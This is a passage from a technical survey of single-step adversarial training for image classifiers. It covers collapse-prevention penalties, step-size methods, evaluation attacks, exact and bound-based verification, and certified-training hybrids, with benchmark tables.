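LIET and FGSM-PGI are within 0.7 points of averaged PGD on both datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET takes 40% as long as averaged PGD and leads it by 0.11 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Pan's newer method, which uses weight resets, is slightly ahead of averaged PGD on both datasets.

NuAT is the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the table on the other two datasets. GradAlign takes longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet and is less robust. A single good result on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other datasets.

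### Keeping the loss close to linear

GradAlign, ELLE and NuAT add a term to the training loss that penalizes sharp changes in the network's behavior near each image, so that FGSM stays reliable.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds the penalty λ · (1 − A) to the FGSM training loss, where A is the gradient alignment and λ sets the penalty's strength. Because A is computed from gradients with respect to the image, reducing the penalty requires differentiating those gradients with respect to the weights. This takes a second pass of backpropagation through the first, which makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM.

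Because alignment ignores the gradient's length, the network cannot lower the penalty just by making its gradients smaller. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared GradAlign with two penalties that do depend on length. One was the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇x L(x)‖². The other, CURE, was the squared length of the difference between the gradients at the image and at the FGSM corner. All three prevented the collapse at ε = 8/255, with robust accuracies between 46.69% and 47.58%. At 16/255, GradAlign reached 28.88% and CURE 25.38%, while the gradient-length penalty averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points.

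GradAlign needs a stronger penalty at larger ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255. They chose these values using test-set results, which can make the reported accuracy slightly too high. The choice does not have to be precise, since any λ from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy at 16/255. Some runs collapsed below this range, and robustness slowly declined above it.

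ELLE also encourages a locally linear loss and takes about half as long as GradAlign in the benchmark. Its failed CIFAR-10 run suggests that its penalty is not always strong enough, at least at the setting used in the benchmark.

NuAT compares the network's outputs for unaltered and perturbed images. It puts the differences for a batch in a matrix, with one row per image and one column per class, and penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For four images whose differences each have length 1, the nuclear norm is 2 if the differences are identical and 4 if they are all at right angles to each other. The penalty therefore falls when the outputs change less, or when the perturbations change the outputs for different images in similar ways. Pan describes the term as penalising differences that are concentrated in a few directions, but for differences of a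 given size, concentration lowers the penalty.

NuAT may fail on the harder datasets because this penalty is too strong. Pan's own method combines the penalty with a squared-difference penalty. With a nuclear-norm weight of 4.0, which worked on CIFAR-10, single runs reached only 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. Reducing the weight to between 1 and 1.25, with a stronger squared-difference penalty on CIFAR-100, produced the method's final scores of 27.15% and 20.47%. Pan tuned these weights for each dataset but took the other methods' scores from the benchmark without retuning those methods, so part of the lead over them could come from tuning.

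### Finding better points with one step

A better starting point for the step can also improve single-step training. FGSM-PGI starts from a perturbation based on gradients from earlier in training instead of a new random one. The search for a harmful perturbation can then continue over many weight updates, although each update still computes only one gradient for the attack.

Reusing earlier perturbations does not always improve robustness. Wong and colleagues started from the previous batch's perturbations, which belonged to different images, and got 42.37% robust accuracy, compared with 44.01% for a random start with the same step size. Storing earlier perturbations for each image avoids this mismatch but takes memory, which could explain why FGSM-PGI needs 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet while plain FGSM needs 4.6 GB.

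Three related methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark start from universal perturbations, which are meant to work on many images at once. Classifiers trained with these methods reached 49.44% to 49.73% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and the methods needed almost no extra memory. LIET's grey-image starts also need little extra memory.

The benchmark scores don't show how much of the gain comes from the better starts, because FGSM-PGI and LIET also penalise differences between the network's predictions. An experiment by Pan suggests that such a penalty can produce much of the gain. On CIFAR-100, Pan trained with the squared-difference penalty, no nuclear-norm term and an ordinary random start. Three runs reached 24.93%, 25.82% and 26.36%, averaging only 0.6 points below FGSM-PGI's score. The effects of keeping the loss smooth and finding better points are therefore hard to separate in the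 strongest methods.

Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step size instead. They tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes and found low accuracy at 2/255 but high accuracy at 6/255. A fixed step can land where the network happens to be correct, so their method, SORA, uses the curvature of the loss to choose the step size.

Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its signs and g′ the gradient at the perturbed image. As the perturbation moves along p, the loss initially rises with slope ‖g‖₁. At the perturbed image the slope is p·g′. SORA tracks a running average of the ratio

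v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁.

If the loss is linear, the slope doesn't change and v is 1. If the slope falls at a constant rate, the loss peaks where the slope reaches zero, at a distance of α/(1 − v) from the start of a step of length α. For example, if the slope has halved by the end of the step (v = 0.5), the peak is two step lengths from the start. If the slope has the same size but the opposite sign by the end of the step (v = −1), the peak is halfway along the step.

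SORA sets its maximum step to α₀/(1 − v), capped at a fixed limit, where α₀ is a constant. It then moves each coordinate by a random amount between zero and this maximum. Calculating the maximum step adds almost no computation, because the weight update already performs nearly all of the backpropagation needed for g′. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA matches or exceeds the robustness of earlier methods, with higher accuracy on unaltered images and the same settings for every dataset. The FastAT Benchmark does not include SORA.

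SORA adjusts the length of the step along the FGSM direction, so it can cover points inside the ball on that line that a full-length step misses. It cannot correct a wrong direction, although it will at least shorten the step when v falls.

A drop in the cosine between g and g′ can also be an early sign of collapse. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment began to fall at the same time, but measuring it requires an extra gradient.

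### Larger perturbations

The gap between single-step and multi-step training grows with ε, even when training does not collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured it on CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN. These are accuracies under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping:

| Dataset and ε | RS-FGSM | FGSM with GradAlign | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
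|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.10% | 47.58% | 48.43% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 28.88% | 9.92% | 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.00% | 42.08% | 47.28% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 24.04% | 14.30% | 38.32% |

On CIFAR-10, GradAlign is 2.5 points behind PGD-10 at 8/255 and 4.4 points behind at 16/255. On SVHN, it is 10 points behind at 8/255 and 14 points behind at 12/255. At 12/255, GradAlign's network is only 5.5 points better than always predicting the most common digit, which would give 18.5%.

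At 16/255, early stopping raises RS-FGSM's robust accuracy from zero to 22.24%, which is still below the 30.65% for PGD-10. Because it cuts training short, early stopping also often makes the network much less accurate on unaltered images.

Taking two steps does not always prevent the collapse either. PGD-2 was unreliable at the larger ε on both datasets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, adding GradAlign to PGD-2 raised its accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80% and reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 0.42.

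At 8/255, classifiers trained with PGD-2 were more robust than those trained with GradAlign on both datasets. Judging by the number of gradients, PGD-2 should also be faster, taking about 1.5 times as long as FGSM, compared with three times for GradAlign. With steps of ε/2, PGD-2 reached 48.43% robust accuracy when it started at the image, but 45.06% when it started at a random point.

These accuracies are less certain at large ε. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 points at 8/255, to 44.54%, and by 8 points at 16/255, to 20.56%. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues reached a lower accuracy at 16/255, 15.70%, with their outlier penalty, although differences in training settings make the comparison rough.

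GradAlign avoided collapse even at 24/255 and 32/255, but the networks were hardly useful. At 32/255, the network correctly classified 23.07% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 12.93% under attack, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Training time and ImageNet

How much time single-step training saves depends on whether we compare runs with the same number of epochs or runs that reach the same robustness. Wong and colleagues measured how long each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. RS-FGSM took 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, and PGD-7 took 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes. Each PGD-7 epoch took about four times as long, but PGD-7 needed fewer epochs, so RS-FGSM was only 2.8 times as fast overall.

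Changes other than the switch to single-step attacks saved far more time. Mądry and colleagues' original PGD training, which used a different network, would have taken almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 run was faster mainly because of its network, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, none of which requires a single-step attack. When they trained with PGD-7 for longer, the classifier reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, compared with 46.06% in 12 minutes for RS-FGSM.

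On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, with RS-FGSM and compared it with "free" training. The results under PGD were similar:

| ε | Method | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | RS-FGSM | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free training | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | RS-FGSM | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free training | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

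Only RS-FGSM used lower-precision arithmetic in this comparison. Free training would take 38.8 hours with the same arithmetic, about three times as long as RS-FGSM. But RS-FGSM's accuracy on unaltered images is 3 to 5 points lower.

Even plain FGSM did not collapse at ε = 2/255 or 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured its robust accuracy as 42.1% and 30.6% respectively, compared with 41.1% and 27.8% for RS-FGSM. GradAlign, which is designed to prevent collapse, reached 41.4% and 30.5%, so it brought no benefit over plain FGSM.

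These results show that the straight-line length of a perturbation cannot predict collapse across datasets. For a 224 × 224 image, a corner of the ball at ε = 2/255 is 3.0 from the centre, compared with only 1.74 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where FGSM collapses. The results do not show that ImageNet is easier for single-step training, because plain FGSM also works on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4/255.

### Fine-tuning large networks

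Single-step training is more stable when the network is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started with an adversarially trained Swin-B, a transformer much larger than a ResNet-18. They fine-tuned it with either FGSM or PGD-7 for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a dataset of photographs in 256 object categories.

When all the weights were updated, classifiers trained with FGSM were 0.9 points less robust than those trained with PGD at 4/255 and 0.3 points less robust at 8/255. The gap was 3.2 points at 12/255, where FGSM training showed the first signs of collapse, and 10 points at 16/255. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness to PGD.

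Across all of Zhao and Bagchi's datasets, FGSM fine-tuning of the Swin-B lost an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, and took about a quarter of the time. The time saving applies only to fine-tuning, because someone must first train the robust network. Zhao and Bagchi also measured accuracy under PGD-10, a weaker test than AutoAttack, and compared the highest accuracy each run reached, which can hide a later collapse.

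A random start and GradAlign were unnecessary in this setting. At 8/255 on Caltech256, average robust accuracy over four ways of fine-tuning was 53.68% for plain FGSM, 53.28% for FGSM with a random start (RS-FGSM) and 53.68% for GradAlign, which took 51% more time than plain FGSM.

Training only the final layer and freezing the rest of the network was the most stable option. FGSM then never collapsed, even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that with fewer trainable weights, the network can't change its features enough to collapse. This fits the evidence that a network must become more curved to collapse, since freezing the features leaves it little freedom to do so.

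FGSM training still fell further behind PGD training as ε grew. With only the final layer trainable, the gap was 1.1 points at 8/255, 3.8 at 16/255 and 5.9 at 32/255. At 32/255, the FGSM network was about half as robust as the PGD network. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also differed more in direction at larger ε. Because these runs did not collapse, Zhao and Bagchi attribute the gap to the weaker attack. Preventing collapse therefore removes only part of single-step training's disadvantage, because at large ε one step still finds less harmful points than several steps do.

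## How can the points no attack has tried be checked?

Attacks used for testing, like those used for training, check only a sample of points in the perturbation ball. PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts computes gradients at only 500 points per image. Because it can miss harmful perturbations elsewhere, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. A lower bound requires a proof that covers the whole ball.

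### What stronger attacks add

A restart runs the attack again from another random point, in case an earlier run got stuck. Restarts made little difference to Wong and colleagues' ImageNet networks. At ε = 4/255, their RS-FGSM network's accuracy was 30.28% with one restart and 30.18% with ten. More runs of the same attack would probably find few other adversarial examples. But if the gradient is misleading in most of the ball, every run can fail for the same reason.

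More steps can carry an attack out of a region where the gradient is misleading. Pan tested a network with three-step and ten-step PGD while its training collapsed. Accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86%, even though PGD-10 showed that the network was losing its robustness. With steps of 2/255, PGD-3 can move a coordinate by at most 6/255, but this limit can't explain why accuracy rose. Pan attributes the rise to gradient masking, in which attacks with few steps stall on a flat part of the loss surface while longer ones still find harmful perturbations. Wong and colleagues' five-step check caught the collapses in their own runs, but Pan's result is a good reason to use more steps.

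AutoAttack adds other kinds of attack. One of its four components, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not affect it. But it sets the values it changes to +ε or −ε, so it searches corners of the ball and can miss harmful points in the interior.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* gives two reasons for combining its four attacks. Each can fail badly on some networks, but at least one always worked well in the paper's tests. Attacks with similar success rates can also succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool a network on 50 of 100 images, and 40 of those images are the same, together they fool it on 60.

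The combined result is still an upper bound. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defences. The leaderboard lists both each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, because other attacks sometimes find more errors.

### Exact verification

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) turns the search for a harmful perturbation into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The inequalities keep every pixel value within ε of its original value and require some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if a solver proves that none exists, the network is robust at every point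 of the ball.

ReLU units are the difficult part, because they are not linear. Suppose a unit's input x stays between l and u for every perturbation in the ball. If l is at least 0, the output y always equals x, and if u is at most 0, y is always 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the program needs a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver may have to consider both values for every unstable unit, so n unstable units can produce 2^n cases. Tjeng and colleagues nevertheless verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units, partly because they could show that a large share of the units were stable. For one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images and proved the rest robust, so its robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%.

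Wong and colleagues used this method to check whether single-step training gives real robustness. They trained two small networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3, one with RS-FGSM and one with PGD-40. Each had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units.

| Training | Under PGD, ε = 0.1 | Verified, ε = 0.1 | Under PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |
| PGD-40 | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |

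The two networks are practically equal at ε = 0.1. Even PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts missed harmful perturbations for about 0.7% of images on the RS-FGSM network and 1.0% on the other.

The proof also covers a region where the RS-FGSM network had hardly trained. Unless a pixel is already fully dark or bright, RS-FGSM with a step of 1.25ε and a constant gradient changes its value by 0.075 to 0.3, and usually by the full 0.3. Almost every training example was therefore outside the smaller ball that the solver checked. The network was still robust throughout that ball for 96.8% of images, so its robustness must have extended to points it did not train on.

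However, this does not establish how robust the network is at ε = 0.3, the radius used in training. The program became too large to solve in a reasonable time at that radius, because a larger ball widens the range of each unit's input and leaves more units unstable. The program also became too large for networks trained on larger datasets.

### How far verification had come by 2026

Newer verifiers use branch and bound. For each incorrect class, they calculate a lower bound on the correct class's lead that holds across the whole ball. If every bound is positive, the image is robust. If not, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, for example by fixing whether one ReLU unit is on or off, and calculates tighter bounds for each case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the splitting continues until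 the verifier has an answer or runs out of time. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics card, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

The best current evidence is in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One set of problems used seven-layer convolutional networks trained to make proofs easier. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. In the table, true robust accuracy is between the share of images it proved robust and that share plus the share on which it ran out of time.

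| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on unaltered images | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255, standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| ε = 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| ε = 8/255, standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| ε = 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

Verification can determine robustness at the usual radius to within about 1.3 percentage points, but only for networks that give up a lot of accuracy to be verifiable. The best single-step methods produce networks that classify about 80% of unaltered images correctly and about 50% under AutoAttack, but their robustness is not guaranteed.

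A network's size alone no longer rules out a proof. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for a network with 138 million parameters, although some allowed changes to only one pixel. It also solved 80% of the problems for two CIFAR-100 networks, one almost identical to a standard ResNet-18. Both CIFAR-100 networks were trained with a bounding method to keep them verifiable. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 problems and left out those that the bounding method alone could prove.

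Networks trained mainly with PGD are harder to verify. The competition included two small vision transformers of this kind, tested at only ε = 1/255. α,β-CROWN solved 61.5% of the problems for these networks. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all of them. But it gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition, and this set contains few known adversarial examples that could expose a false proof. None of the problem sets tests a full-size ResNet-18 trained with FGSM or PGD at 8/255, so attacks remain the main evidence for such networks.

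The competition also showed that an attack can miss many harmful inputs. In one artificial set of 60 problems, the designers hid harmful inputs that PGD has difficulty finding. A simple tool that searched for them with PGD found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Enclosing the whole ball with intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a much faster way to prove robustness. It replaces each pixel value with the range the perturbation allows, then calculates a range for every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and the input ranges have centres c and extend by r in either direction. The output ranges then have centres Wc + b and extend by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range.

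Here is a small network with two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε = 0.1. Its hidden layer computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂,

followed by ReLU units. The correct class leads the other class by h₁ − h₂ − 0.5.

1. The perturbation allows x₁ to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. This gives h₁ a range of 0.8 to 1.2 and h₂ a range of 0 to 0.4. The ReLU units change nothing, because neither range includes negative numbers.
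3. The lowest possible lead is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the highest is 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7.

The lower bound is negative, so IBP cannot prove that the network is robust. But the network is robust, because x₁ cancels out and the lead is 2x₂ − 0.5, which stays between 0.1 and 0.5. IBP combined the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, but no single image has both values.

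Unlike an attack, IBP accounts for every point in the ball, but it also allows for outputs that no point in the ball can produce. In this example, the true worst two-class cross-entropy loss is 0.64, and IBP's bound is 0.74. Training on the IBP loss penalises the network for the extra 0.10. The network can reduce this penalty by using smaller weights or by avoiding combinations of features whose changes would cancel out. Some of those features may be useful for classification, so loose bounds can reduce accuracy.

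The excess can also grow with every layer. In the example, IBP's range for the lead is twice as wide as the true range. If each of 17 layers doubled the width relative to the true range, the final range would be about 131,000 times as wide as the true one.

### Combining interval bounds with single-step attacks

Certified training uses such bounds in the loss so that a verifier can later prove the network robust. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether the same bounds could prevent catastrophic overfitting. They combined the loss at a single-step adversarial example, L_adv, with the IBP loss in two ways:

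MTL-IBP: (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP

Exp-IBP: L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1. Very loose bounds raise the Exp-IBP loss far less than the MTL-IBP loss. If L_adv is 2, L_IBP is 10 billion and α is 0.01, MTL-IBP gives a loss of about 100 million and Exp-IBP gives 2.5. This matters for deep networks because, before training, the IBP loss of the paper's ResNet-18 was more than 10 billion times that of its five- and seven-layer networks.

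Their third method, ForwAbs, penalizes the width of the output ranges. It calculates an upper bound on these widths by starting with 2ε for each pixel value and multiplying by |W| at every layer. For the small network above, this gives widths of 0.4 for each hidden unit and 0.8 for the lead, the same as IBP.

All three methods prevented the collapse when De Palma and colleagues added them to plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255 and ε = 24/255. Without the extra term, FGSM training collapsed about halfway through at 8/255 and by epoch 3 at 24/255. The ForwAbs penalty depends only on ε and the weights, so it adds no information about particular points in the ball. Its success is further evidence that training can avoid the collapse without using more points from the ball.

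With N-FGSM as the attack, all three methods also prevented the collapse at 20/255 and 24/255. At 24/255 they took less time than PGD-5 training and produced networks that were more robust under AutoAttack. The IBP loss adds roughly two evaluations of the network to each update, and ForwAbs adds one. But De Palma and colleagues had chosen the settings for robustness at 24/255. With these settings, the networks were much less robust than N-FGSM networks at 12/255, and their accuracy on unaltered images fell considerably.

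They also trained a seven-layer network for 160 epochs, choosing separate settings for most radii. These are average accuracies under AutoAttack over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
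| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

At 8/255, where N-FGSM training did not collapse, the bounds added less than a percentage point. At the larger radii, they made training work where it otherwise failed. Training on the IBP loss alone, without any attack, even beat PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 24/255. Its interval bounds proved 16.56% of test images robust at 24/255, so the true robust accuracy is between 16.56% and 16.73%. An undiscovered attack could therefore lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.17 points, but random guessing among the ten classes would already score 10%.

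The benefits were smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the three methods kept the ResNet-18 from collapsing at 20/255 and above, but they greatly reduced average robustness at radii below 24/255. ELLE was more robust there at every radius. On the house-number dataset SVHN, N-FGSM alone did not collapse at any radius tested, up to 12/255, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues attribute that collapse to MTL-IBP's sensitivity to very large bounds in deep networks.
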